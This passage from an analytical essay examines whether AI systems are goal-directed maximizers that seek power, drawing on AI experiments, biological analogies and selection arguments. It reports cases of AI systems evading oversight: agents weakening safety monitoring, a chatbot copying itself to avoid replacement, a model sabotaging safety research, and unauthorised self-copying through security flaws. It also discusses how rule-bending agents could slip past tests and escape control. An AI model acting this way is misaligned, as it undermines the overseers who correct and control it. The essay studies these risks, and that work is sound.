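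As Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge, MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. They reply that zero is also the highest score available in the grid without cheese, so all behaviours there are equally goal-directed toward cheese. This reply does little damage, because a score of zero just means that the mouse's moves give us no evidence. The bigger problem is that the mouse may really be searching for cheese, as a salmon may be heading for a stream that has dried up, and MEG cannot detect this. To find out, researchers would have to put the mouse in a grid that contains cheese.

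Deciding how finely to describe a goal is harder, since the mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese. In the cliff game, MacDermott and colleagues widened the target from one square to three, and the best strategy's score for reaching it fell from 37.8 to 16.8 because more ways of behaving now led to success. But when they used a program to search for the utility function that best fitted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed above 32. The agent always went to the nearest squares of the target, so a narrower goal than the one it had been rewarded for explained its behaviour better.

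Researchers only need to distinguish between the rival descriptions of a system's goal that matter for safety. For example, they can tell an agent to stop partway through a task and see whether its goal was to finish whatever happens or to finish unless someone intervenes.

Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse that competes for the same piece of cheese, so each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. MEG assumes a single agent whose surroundings don't respond to its strategy. Methods from game theory can handle two agents, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This limits the measure's use on current AI systems, which often work in teams.

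Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because each one only measures how well a system fits somebody's model of an agent. They would rather observe how AI agents behave in realistic simulations. But we can still compare systems under the same model. A mouse that goes to the cheese every time gives stronger evidence of a goal than one that goes 80% of the time, even if we could have used a different model.

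### How much of its ability a model uses

A system can fail because it lacks the skill to succeed or because it doesn't apply the skill it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as a fraction:

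GD = (R<sub>actual</sub> − R<sub>random</sub>) / (R<sub>full</sub> − R<sub>random</sub>)

R<sub>actual</sub> is how well the model does on average, R<sub>random</sub> is how well it would do by acting at random, and R<sub>full</sub> is how well it would do if it fully used its abilities. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower. If acting at random would give a tower of 15 centimetres, full use of the model's abilities would give 18, and the model averages 17, its score is 2/3. A model with poor abilities can score 1 if it does as well as those abilities allow.

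Everitt and colleagues used four tasks with three to five simulated blocks:

- Information Gathering: build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model doesn't know the heights, but it can take as many imprecise measurements as it likes.
- Cognitive Effort: given the heights, divide the blocks between two towers so that the lower tower is as tall as possible.
- Plan and Execute: choose the same kind of division and build the towers, although each action has a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appear.
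- Combined Task: do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

To estimate a model's abilities, researchers tested it on parts of each task separately. For example, they asked it only to find the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then used these errors to simulate how well the model would do on the whole task if it did each part as well as it had alone.

One study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall on the two tasks that required measuring was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model.

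The clearest failure was careless measurement. Every model measured each block fewer times when finding the height was only part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro once measured each block a single time, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. The length of the conversation doesn't fully explain this, because the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in one long conversation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

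A model that measures only once may be pursuing another goal rather than being careless. Developers often train models to keep their answers short, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this could conflict with stacking blocks precisely. Their score covers only the goal stated in the prompt, so it cannot detect goals that a model acquired in training. In the terms of the earlier accounts, it measures persistence toward an extrinsic purpose. In one extra test, the researchers checked whether the model started again after a tower of blocks collapsed partway through.

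### Reading goals from inside a network

If goals are inner representations, researchers should look for them inside the network. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trained a classifier to do something like this with Llama-2-7B, a small language model from Meta. They trained copies of the model further on math problems. For some copies, the loss covered every piece of text in each solution, while for others it covered only one piece chosen at random. They likened the second kind of training to rewarding an agent so rarely that it has to plan far ahead. The classifier learned to use a copy's internal activity to tell which kind of training it had received, and it could still do so when the copies had trained on a different set of math problems. In preliminary results, its accuracy was more than 70% for copies trained on every piece of text.

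This shows that training leaves traces that a classifier can recognize, but it is doubtful that those traces reflect a goal. A model that learned from one random word per solution didn't have to plan any further ahead than a model that learned from every word. Xu and Rivera appeal to Dennett, but they labeled each copy by how they had trained it, so in practice their test is closer to the selection account than to the representation account. The agent that kept collecting keys showed that a system's training doesn't settle what it will pursue.

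Rajcic and Søgaard tried to read goals directly from a network's weights, the strengths of its connections. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into two groups. They then used a second network to predict from the weights alone which task each network had learned. With enough networks for a reliable result, the predictions were no better than chance, whether the second network was linear or nonlinear. They conclude that so many different sets of weights can carry out a task that they share no distinctive pattern.

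We can learn little about large language models from this result. The small networks sorted points and then stopped, so on most of the accounts discussed here they had no goals to find. Goals would also be especially hard to find in raw weights. If we swap two units in the middle of a network, along with all their connections, the network behaves the same but the list of weights changes. Ten such units can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways without changing the network's behavior. Researchers who study large models usually record the network's activity as it processes a known input, and they can compare many recordings from one network instead of comparing a thousand networks.

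Part of the objection does apply to AI systems. A large network can do the same task in even more ways, so a detector that works on one model may fail on the next.

### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a complete text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The model chose the best move 97% of the time on grids 7 squares wide and 79% on grids 15 squares wide. Rotating the grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as usually going right.

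In one version, the model had to collect a key to get past a locked door, and it succeeded in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a useless key, it collected the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games. Unlike the agent in the earlier maze experiment, the model usually ignored the key when collecting it meant a detour, but it still had a weak tendency to move toward a key it didn't need for its task.

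The researchers then trained a separate network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions were correct for roughly 70% of squares, and even on the largest grids they usually placed the model and the goal within a couple of squares of their true positions. The researchers used these reconstructions to test whether the model made wrong moves because it had lost track of its goal or because it was pursuing the goal with an inaccurate map of the grid. On average, 57.9% of its wrong moves would have been the best move if the reconstructed map had been correct.

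Some of these matches must be luck, because there are only four possible moves and often two are equally good. Still, the test can account for mistaken beliefs, which purely behavioural measures cannot.

The researchers could also read some of the model's plans from its activity. After the model had reasoned about its move, they predicted the next step correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. Before it reasoned, they predicted all of the next five moves correctly only 7% of the time, though guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time.

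The representation account also requires an inner state to help cause the behaviour, so these findings are promising but incomplete. Arghal and colleagues altered the model's activity to test whether its moves would change. Changes at a single layer of the network, in the places where they had read the map, had no effect. Changes to all layers at once did affect the moves, but only at certain points in the text, and such a broad change shows little about which state guides the model. The map may therefore reflect information in the model without guiding its moves. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes interventions of this kind to distinguish systems that store information about a goal from those that only appear to have one.

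### Does goal-directedness rise with capability?

Everitt and colleagues found little relation between how well a model did the separate parts of a task and how fully it used those abilities on the whole task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, for example, built a specified pair of towers almost perfectly, but did no better than other models when they also had to choose the towers. This is evidence against a close link, though eight models are too few to rule one out. The score for how fully a model uses its abilities also divides by ability, so a more skilled model has to achieve more to get the same score.

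Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached the question through mistakes. One of them, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, had suggested in 2023 that as systems become more intelligent, their behaviour becomes harder to explain by a single goal. If a capable AI causes harm, it might do so by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by acting inconsistently. To tell these apart, Hägele and colleagues gave models the same question many times and split the error into two parts:

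error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. A bus that is always ten minutes late has an average squared error of 100, all of it bias. A bus that is ten minutes early half the time and ten minutes late the other half has the same error, all of it variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first bus and 1 for the second. For multiple-choice questions, they used a related formula based on probabilities.

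Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, an open family of models from Alibaba. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, but difficulty didn't fully explain the pattern. When the researchers divided attempts at the same question into longer and shorter ones, variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer attempts, even though both groups were about equally accurate.

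On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to that point, but bias fell faster with size than variance did. The networks seemed to learn the correct target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

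Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are likely to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. However, they measure incoherence as variance's share of the error, so it can rise while a system becomes more consistent. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40, while a larger one has 5 and 10. Incoherence rises from 0.4 to 0.67, but the larger model's answers vary much less. A task that is hard for one model may also be easy for a later one, and on easy tasks larger models made more coherent errors. People will probably keep giving AI harder tasks as it improves, so both trends could continue.

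It is also unclear how much errors of this kind reveal about goals. A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer to a science question may just have a false belief, and a model that is trying hard to answer correctly may give different answers when it is unsure. A system that pursued a harmful outcome by a different route each time would look inconsistent if we compared its actions, even though reaching one outcome by many routes is what Nagel meant by plasticity. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear correct answers and believe these involved little conflict between what training rewarded and what people wanted. They accept that where the two conflict, bias could come to dominate as models improve.

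### What models say about shutdown and resources

Researchers can also look for dangerous goals by describing a situation to a model and checking whether its answer includes steps such as avoiding shutdown. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used this method on OLMo-3, whose developers released copies from many stages of its training. The 76 scenarios covered evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, deception and pretending to share people's values. A second language model judged whether each answer showed the behaviour being tested.

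The 7-billion-parameter version showed it in 25.0% of scenarios after training on example answers and in 38.2% after further training on preferred and rejected answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as math and coding. The figure reached 46.1% early in this stage, after 200 steps, but fell to 11.8% in the finished model. In a 32-billion-parameter version, the figure fell from 35.5% after training on example answers to 22.4% at the end.

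These results partly support a link with capability, because the larger model gave more such answers at both stages where the researchers compared the two. But the difference was only eight scenarios out of 76 each time, and only two models from one family were compared. The changes during training are evidence against the link. The model gave fewer answers of this kind by the end of reinforcement learning, although many people would expect that stage to make a model start valuing power as a means, since it rewards results. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a program which checks one math answer gives a model little reason to seek resources or avoid shutdown. Training on long projects, where money and time help, might have a different effect.

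The scenarios measure a model's stated behaviour, which could differ from its actual behaviour. Some of them also nearly invite bad behaviour. In one, the model is asked how it would handle climate sceptics at a conference, including steps that people "may not immediately notice". A second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at the peak. The decline is probably real, since agreement was highest, at 88%, for the finished model, but the exact percentages are uncertain. As Alparslan and colleagues recognize, the answers don't show whether the model has a corresponding goal, so using this test doesn't require accepting any of the accounts.

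### Long tasks and assigned goals

The best evidence that goal-directedness rises with capability comes from what agents can now do. In early 2025, models often failed to measure a block twice. By late 2026, the strongest public models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, can work on long tasks alone or in large teams. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had worked for 88 hours to solve a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run it completed, with the model's safeguards off and nobody defending the network.

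On the feedback account, these agents have goals while they work, as Soares predicted for systems that succeed at long tasks. Everitt and colleagues' results may therefore be out of date. Longer reasoning evidently doesn't have to end in confusion if an agent can check and correct its work. Hägele and colleagues found something similar on a small scale. When they averaged several of o4-mini's answers to a question, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers. They caution that an agent acting in the world often can't undo a step and try again.

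In both examples, people chose the target, so the agents' persistence is not evidence of goals that last from one task to the next. Persistence can still cause trouble without such goals. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, possibly because they were too persistent in carrying out routine instructions.

To find a lasting goal, researchers could give the same network many unrelated tasks, including some with opposite aims, and look for an outcome that it favours in all of them. None of these measures fully does this. The score that Everitt and colleagues use leaves out any goal the prompt doesn't mention, and MEG would detect one only if researchers thought to include the right outcome. The model's movement toward the useless key in the maze, without being asked, is a small example of what such a test might find. It would be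 useful to know whether more capable models are better at ignoring the key or at collecting it on the way to the goal.

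## Whether living things maximize

Even an AI system with one goal that persisted across all its tasks might not be a maximizer, although the second step of the argument holds that it would be or become one. Organisms are a good test because they persistently pursue food and mates, and many biologists describe them as maximizing their fitness.

### Fitness as an organism's goal

Biologists often explain behaviour by treating the organism as an agent that tries to maximize its fitness, which is roughly the number of surviving offspring it leaves. Worker honeybees, for example, eat eggs laid by other workers, and a biologist may say they do this because they want the hive to raise the queen's offspring instead. Okasha points out that the bee doesn't literally want anything, because its nervous system is too simple and its behaviour too rigid. It is only responding to its hormones. The explanation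 is about why natural selection favoured egg-eating, and it treats the function of the behaviour as if it were the bee's goal.

Okasha still thinks this way of talking is useful, since it implies that all of an animal's traits evolved because they served one overall goal, the animal's fitness. Okasha calls this unity of purpose, and a list of the traits' functions would leave it out. People need something similar to count as agents. If someone's goals conflict badly enough, or their actions keep defeating their goals, we can no longer say what they are trying to do.

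The fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* partly fails the condition. Most of its traits help it to reproduce, but one trait, found in some males, helps only their X chromosome. A male normally passes his X to his daughters and his Y to his sons. These males carry a variant X with genes that destroy the sperm carrying the Y, which leaves them with far fewer working sperm. Suppose a normal male has 100 offspring and a male with the variant has only 80. The normal male passes his X to 50 of them, while the other male has only daughters and passes the variant to all 80. The variant can therefore spread even though males carrying it have fewer offspring.

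Okasha also imagines a gene that makes a female mouse kill any of her pups that lack a copy of it. Such a gene could spread, although selection would favour other genes that suppressed it. We could explain the killing by evolution, but not by anything the mouse is "trying" to achieve, because it leaves her with fewer surviving pups. A parasite can have a similar effect. An ant infected by a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is likely to eat it. The fluke needs to get inside a sheep to complete its life cycle. The ant still forages like any other ant, so it seems to pursue two incompatible goals.

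Okasha regards these as exceptions, because organisms have evolved ways to suppress conflict among their genes. When an animal makes sperm or eggs, for example, each of its two copies of a gene normally has an even chance of ending up in any one of them, so a gene can usually spread only by helping the whole animal. Describing organisms as agents therefore captures a real pattern, but one weaker than maximizing. An animal has unity of purpose if its traits all contribute to the same result, even if nothing in it compares its options by how much they contribute to that result.

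### Habits that used to pay

An animal that pursued fitness itself would change its behaviour whenever a different behaviour would leave it more descendants. Some male jewel beetles in Western Australia try to mate with discarded beer bottles, whose shiny brown glass resembles the wing cases of a very large female. A beetle that pursued fitness would ignore the bottles. These beetles instead approach large, shiny brown objects, which worked well for finding mates before people began discarding bottles.

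In an essay for Human Progress, the philosopher Maarten Boudry describes how evolution gives animals a collection of goals more immediate than reproduction, which tended to lead to reproduction in the surroundings where they evolved. People pursue food, status and friendship, but few do so to spread their genes. Even the goal of staying alive has exceptions, since a honeybee can die from stinging.

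An animal might still maximize something other than fitness, such as the energy it gets from food. If it ranked its options on one fixed scale, adding a poor option shouldn't change how it chooses between two better ones. But when experimenters offered wild hummingbirds two artificial flowers and then added a third, worse one, the birds' preference between the first two changed. The birds might still be maximizing if they learned something about their surroundings from the third flower, or if their scale is more complicated than we thought. But if we allow enough complications, we can describe any behaviour as maximizing, even that of Shah's twitching creature.

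Natural selection may therefore produce animals that look well designed for leaving descendants without producing any animal that works out how to leave the most. Any maximizing happens over many generations of a population, and each animal inherits only the resulting habits and wants.

### Enough food, dormant seeds and dying cells

Most animals stop eating long before the food runs out. A lion that has eaten its fill may rest all the next day while prey grazes nearby. Hunger works partly like a thermostat, keeping the body's reserves near a set point instead of maximizing them. Fat cells release a hormone called leptin, which reduces appetite as those reserves grow. The few people born without working leptin are constantly hungry and become severely obese as small children, and injecting the hormone reduces their appetite. So an animal stops eating because it has a mechanism for stopping,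 which evolved because being too fat is harmful. Having a goal such as getting food does not by itself make the animal stop.

Some organisms respond to scarcity by doing almost nothing. Certain bacteria form spores when they starve, and the spores can survive for years, nearly inactive, until food returns. The cell that builds the spore dies in the process. Seeds can stay dormant even longer. One date palm seed from the ancient fortress of Masada, in Israel, sprouted after about 2,000 years.

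Many desert plants keep some of their seeds dormant even in a wet year. Suppose that wet and dry years are equally likely, that each seed that sprouts produces four seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one, and that every dormant seed survives. If all the seeds sprout, each produces an average of two, the highest average possible, but the line dies out in the first dry year. If only a third sprout, the number of seeds doubles in a wet year (4/3 + 2/3 = 2) and shrinks by a third in a dry one, so over one year of each kind it grows by a third. We can describe plants that hold seeds back this way as maximizing long-run growth, but they don't maximize the expected number of seeds next year.

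Some cells also die for the good of the body. As the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* develops, it produces 1,090 cells, not counting those that become sperm or eggs, and 131 of them die on a fixed schedule. Okasha lists programmed cell death among the mechanisms that suppress conflict inside organisms. Because the worm benefits, its dying cells are not evidence against the view that the worm maximizes fitness, and neither are the plants' dormant seeds. But they are evidence against assuming that anything with a goal, or with parts that work toward one, will try to keep itself running and gather all it can.

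### Hoards, herds and tumours

Other organisms gather far more than they need. In a good autumn, a Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, hides tens of thousands of pine seeds, often more than it will eat. The nutcracker differs from the lion partly because it can store seeds all over a mountainside, whereas meat spoils, so the lion can use little more than it can eat at once. Money keeps even better than seeds, so the lion's restraint is poor evidence about how an AI system would treat money.

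Hoarding does not require much understanding. A squirrel reared by hand in a bare cage, with no experience of soil or winter, will go through the motions of burying a nut on a hard floor. It scratches the floor, pushes the nut down and pats imaginary earth over it.

Animals that stop eating when they are full can still deplete their food supply as a group. In 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island, in the Bering Sea, where they had no predators. By 1963 there were about 6,000, and they had eaten most of the lichen they relied on in winter. After the severe winter that followed, only a few dozen were left. The herd depleted its food even though each reindeer had a limited appetite, because nothing limited the herd's size. AI agents that each use a modest amount of computing power could cause the same problem if they can start more agents.

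Cancer cells have lost the controls that make other cells stop dividing or die. Tumours release chemicals that make new blood vessels grow toward them, bringing more food and oxygen. A tumour can keep growing this way until it kills the person it depends on.

Tumours and bacteria seek resources vigorously without brains, and bacteria in a rich broth double their numbers every 20 minutes or so. The presence of vigorous resource-seeking in nature is therefore not evidence that intelligence produces it. Intelligence does greatly affect how much a species can obtain. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* attributes human dominance to intelligence, especially the collective kind, and reports that people and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total mass of mammals. But the ancestors of humans sought food and territory long before they were clever, so we can't learn from the human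 case whether intelligence would create such drives in something that lacked them.

### When to leave a patch of berries

A maximizer may also leave resources behind. Suppose a bird feeds on patches of berries that each hold 100 grams. The berries get harder to find as it eats, so after *t* minutes in a patch it has eaten

100*t* / (*t* + 5)

grams. That gives 50 grams after 5 minutes, about 67 after 10 and 80 after 20. If it takes *T* minutes to fly to the next patch, the bird's average intake is

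R(*t*) = [100*t* / (*t* + 5)] / (*t* + *T*)

grams a minute. This average is highest when *t* is the square root of 5*T*. When the flight takes 20 minutes, the best stay is 10 minutes. The bird eats about 67 grams in a 30-minute cycle, or 2.2 grams a minute, and leaves a third of the food. Staying for either 5 or 20 minutes would give it only 2 grams a minute. When the flight takes 5 minutes, the best stay is also 5 minutes. The bird then gets 5 grams a minute and leaves half the food.

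In both cases the bird should leave when the patch's current yield falls to the average for the whole cycle. The ecologist Eric Charnov published the general result in 1976 as the marginal value theorem. A bird that maximized the food it took from one patch would never leave, because there would always be a little more to find.

The model assumes that the bird maximizes, so it can't show that animals don't. It does show that something can maximize a rate without exhausting a resource. A bird can also leave more food in each patch and still eat more overall. In ten hours, the bird with the long flights visits 20 patches and eats about 1,330 grams, while the bird with the short flights leaves more in each patch but visits 60 and eats 3,000 grams.

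### Can a survival drive exist without evolution?

Organisms seek resources because lineages that failed to get enough of them died out. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that AI systems lack a survival instinct because they have no such history. They wrote that intelligence helps animals survive but, like horns, does not create a drive to dominate. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance. Such a difference within one species is hard to explain by intelligence.

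The argument gives a good reason not to expect AI to have a survival instinct, but a system could try to survive as a means to something else, as Omohundro's chess robot would. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton expects this of any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replies that human intelligence doesn't work this way. Someone who fetches a cup of coffee doesn't first gather all the world's resources and make sure nobody can stop them.

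Hinton told an audience about a chatbot that copied itself to another server after learning that people were going to replace it. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to achieve its goal at all costs, and an email in the test explained how it could copy itself. The test is therefore poor evidence of a survival instinct. It fits Hinton's argument about means somewhat better, since the chatbot's stated goal was to promote renewable energy, not to survive, but the instructions left it little to work out.

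### Competition among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI is subject to natural selection. Following the biologist Richard Lewontin, he holds that selection occurs, with or without DNA, wherever individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems differ from one another, developers base new ones on old ones, and companies copy those that succeed. Hendrycks expects an agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" to outperform one that never breaks the law, because it has more options. Like the liver fluke, it could spread in ways that harm others without intending harm.

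Suppose 1% of the agents in use bend the rules and earn more than the others, so companies copy them 20% more often in each round. After 26 rounds, rule-benders make up more than half of all agents, even if nobody wanted this result.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have produced many gentle and obedient dogs, largely by keeping aggressive ones from reproducing. Lewontin's conditions cover any kind of selection, but Hendrycks's prediction of selfishness assumes that nobody directs the selection. Boudry and Friederich therefore think we should ask who controls reproduction. GPT-5 exists because people decided to build it, not because GPT-4 outcompeted its rivals and reproduced, and people can discard systems that show signs of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated AI isn't necessarily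 safe, because an army could breed AI to kill, just as people have bred dogs to fight.

Suppose developers find and scrap a third of the rule-bending agents in each round. The number of these agents relative to the others then changes by a factor of 1.2 × 2/3 = 0.8, so they become rarer. The same happens whenever developers scrap more than one in six per round. The two sides could agree on how selection works and still disagree about the outcome, which depends on how well people can detect the traits they don't want and whether they have reason to remove them.

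Boudry and Friederich give some grounds for optimism about motives. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because of regulation and partly because passengers avoid airlines they consider dangerous. But passengers risk their own lives on an unsafe airline, whereas an AI agent that breaks the law may harm other people while its owner profits, so AI customers may have less reason to insist on safety.

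Detection is also difficult. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, and so may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that dog breeders also worked for thousands of years without knowing about genes. However, a dog can't work out what its breeder is looking for. Boudry and Friederich objected that an AI that hides its selfishness to avoid being scrapped would have to be selfish already, which makes the argument circular. This objection is fair for deliberate deception, but hiding need not be deliberate. Agents that happen to bend the rules only in situations the tests don't cover will pass the tests and spread, just as moths with good camouflage do.

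### Escape from the breeder

Everyone in this debate thinks AI systems that reproduced without human control would be dangerous. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call this an ecosystem scenario, and contrast it with a breeder scenario, in which people choose which systems reproduce. In Tierra, an experiment in which self-copying programs competed for memory and processing time, parasites evolved that nobody had designed. In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues point out that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and exploited security flaws to do so without permission. This copying is one of the things evolution needs, though it is not yet evolution.

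Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also object to comparing AI systems with farm animals. People bred farm animals for traits such as the taste of their milk, but they select AI systems for greater cognitive ability, which could erode the advantage that lets humans control them. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that chess computers have become far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. This example shows that skill doesn't always bring a wish to escape, but it is weak evidence about agents that can write code and use the internet, because a chess program can't act outside its game.

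If self-copying systems escaped, attempts to remove them would favour those that were hardest to remove, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this, but expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But a parasite that wiped out its hosts would usually die out too, and an AI system that could run without people would not be under that constraint.

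### From organisms to trained networks

All of an animal's ancestors, going back more than three billion years, survived long enough to reproduce. Training does not test a network in this way, because when the network does badly, the algorithm adjusts it and training continues. So we shouldn't expect a trained network to have an animal's fear of death. Boudry goes further, saying that a language model would sit there until the end of time if nobody asked it anything. This describes a chatbot better than an agent that works for days on one instruction. Training on long tasks could also reward habits that help an agent keep running, even if nobody chose to reward survival.

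The difference between what a process favours and what its products pursue probably does carry over to trained networks, because it doesn't depend on DNA or death. Selection favoured beetles that mated successfully, and the beetles came to pursue shiny brown things, much as the agent in the mazes came to collect keys. So although training increases a network's reward, we can't infer that the network maximizes it.

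Networks may have more unity of purpose than flies. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter to lower the same loss, so one parameter can't spread at the expense of the rest as the fly's X chromosome does. Different stages of training could still leave a network with conflicting tendencies. Even a perfectly unified network might be like the bee, whose traits nearly all serve one end although nothing in the bee represents that end.

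The evidence on restraint is harder to apply to AI. Lions stop eating because overeating harmed their ancestors, and an AI system will have a comparable limit only if its designers or training provide one. Organisms show that a capable system can stop when it has enough, but they give no reason to think this happens automatically.

The pace of biological evolution is also a poor guide. Boudry expects dangerous drives to appear only if someone programs them or after thousands of generations of undirected selection. But in its announcement of the paper on evolvable AI, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes that AI systems could pass on what they learn and improve themselves by design, whereas organisms have to wait for useful mutations. If an escaped system could do this, it might need far fewer generations than an animal to become good at surviving.

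## From maximizing to seeking power

Even a maximizing AI system would threaten people only if it had a reason to take power from them. The third step of the argument holds that almost any goal would lead a maximizer to value power as a means, and the fourth that the maximizer would pursue power on a dangerous scale. Defenders of both steps rely on instrumental convergence. The online explainer *Instrumental convergence* uses the example of a superintelligent agent that wants either paperclips or diamonds. Even if we don't know which it wants, we can guess with some confidence that it will try to get more matter, energy and computing power.

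### Three claims in one thesis

Bostrom's thesis starts from the claim that some things, such as survival and resources, would help agents succeed at many different goals in many different circumstances. From this he inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad separates the premise from the conclusion, and adds a third claim that the argument about AI needs:

- Goal Realization: several things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
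- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Even if power would help an agent achieve its goals, the agent may not be likely to seek it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, remarks that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and he might fail. It's also not obvious what it means for one thing to promote a goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* considers two kinds of account of this and questions whether they support a dangerous form of the instrumental convergence thesis.

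The third claim is much stronger than the second. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, but he thinks most people find world domination both unappealing and out of reach. Seizing great power would mean sacrificing too many other things they care about. The same could be true of a maximizer, because its single scale could give weight to people's welfare, fairness and the law. Knowing that a system maximizes therefore doesn't tell us how much harm it would accept in exchange for power.

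Defenders of the argument usually reply that an AI system's values will probably differ from ours. Thorstad answers that a small difference isn't enough. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would hardly overthrow humanity for that reason alone. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a more alarming example, in which a machine told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so it can run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, which rejected it because the point of curing cancer is to save lives and prevent suffering. He also thinks a model that has learned from text on nearly every subject is unlikely to start hoarding keys, as the simple agent in the mazes did.

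GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that language models understand what people mean by such instructions, but weaker evidence about what they will do. The language model in the text maze sometimes picked up a key it didn't need. Anthropic's model that learned to cheat sometimes tried to sabotage safety research, though it could presumably have explained why this was wrong. But neither case comes close to an attempt to disempower humanity, so Thorstad can still say that no known example shows misalignment on the scale the argument needs.

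### Power as the value of the best available future

Some researchers have tried to prove that power is a convergent goal instead of relying on examples. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a standard model from reinforcement learning. The environment has a finite number of states, and in each state the agent can take actions that lead to other states. A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent receives whenever it is in that state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

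The model discounts later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives *t* steps from now by γ<sup>*t*</sup>, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it arrives on the next step and 0.81 if it arrives on the one after. A policy is optimal if no other policy gives a higher discounted total.

Turner and colleagues think of power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure the power that a state *s* gives an agent as follows:

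POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

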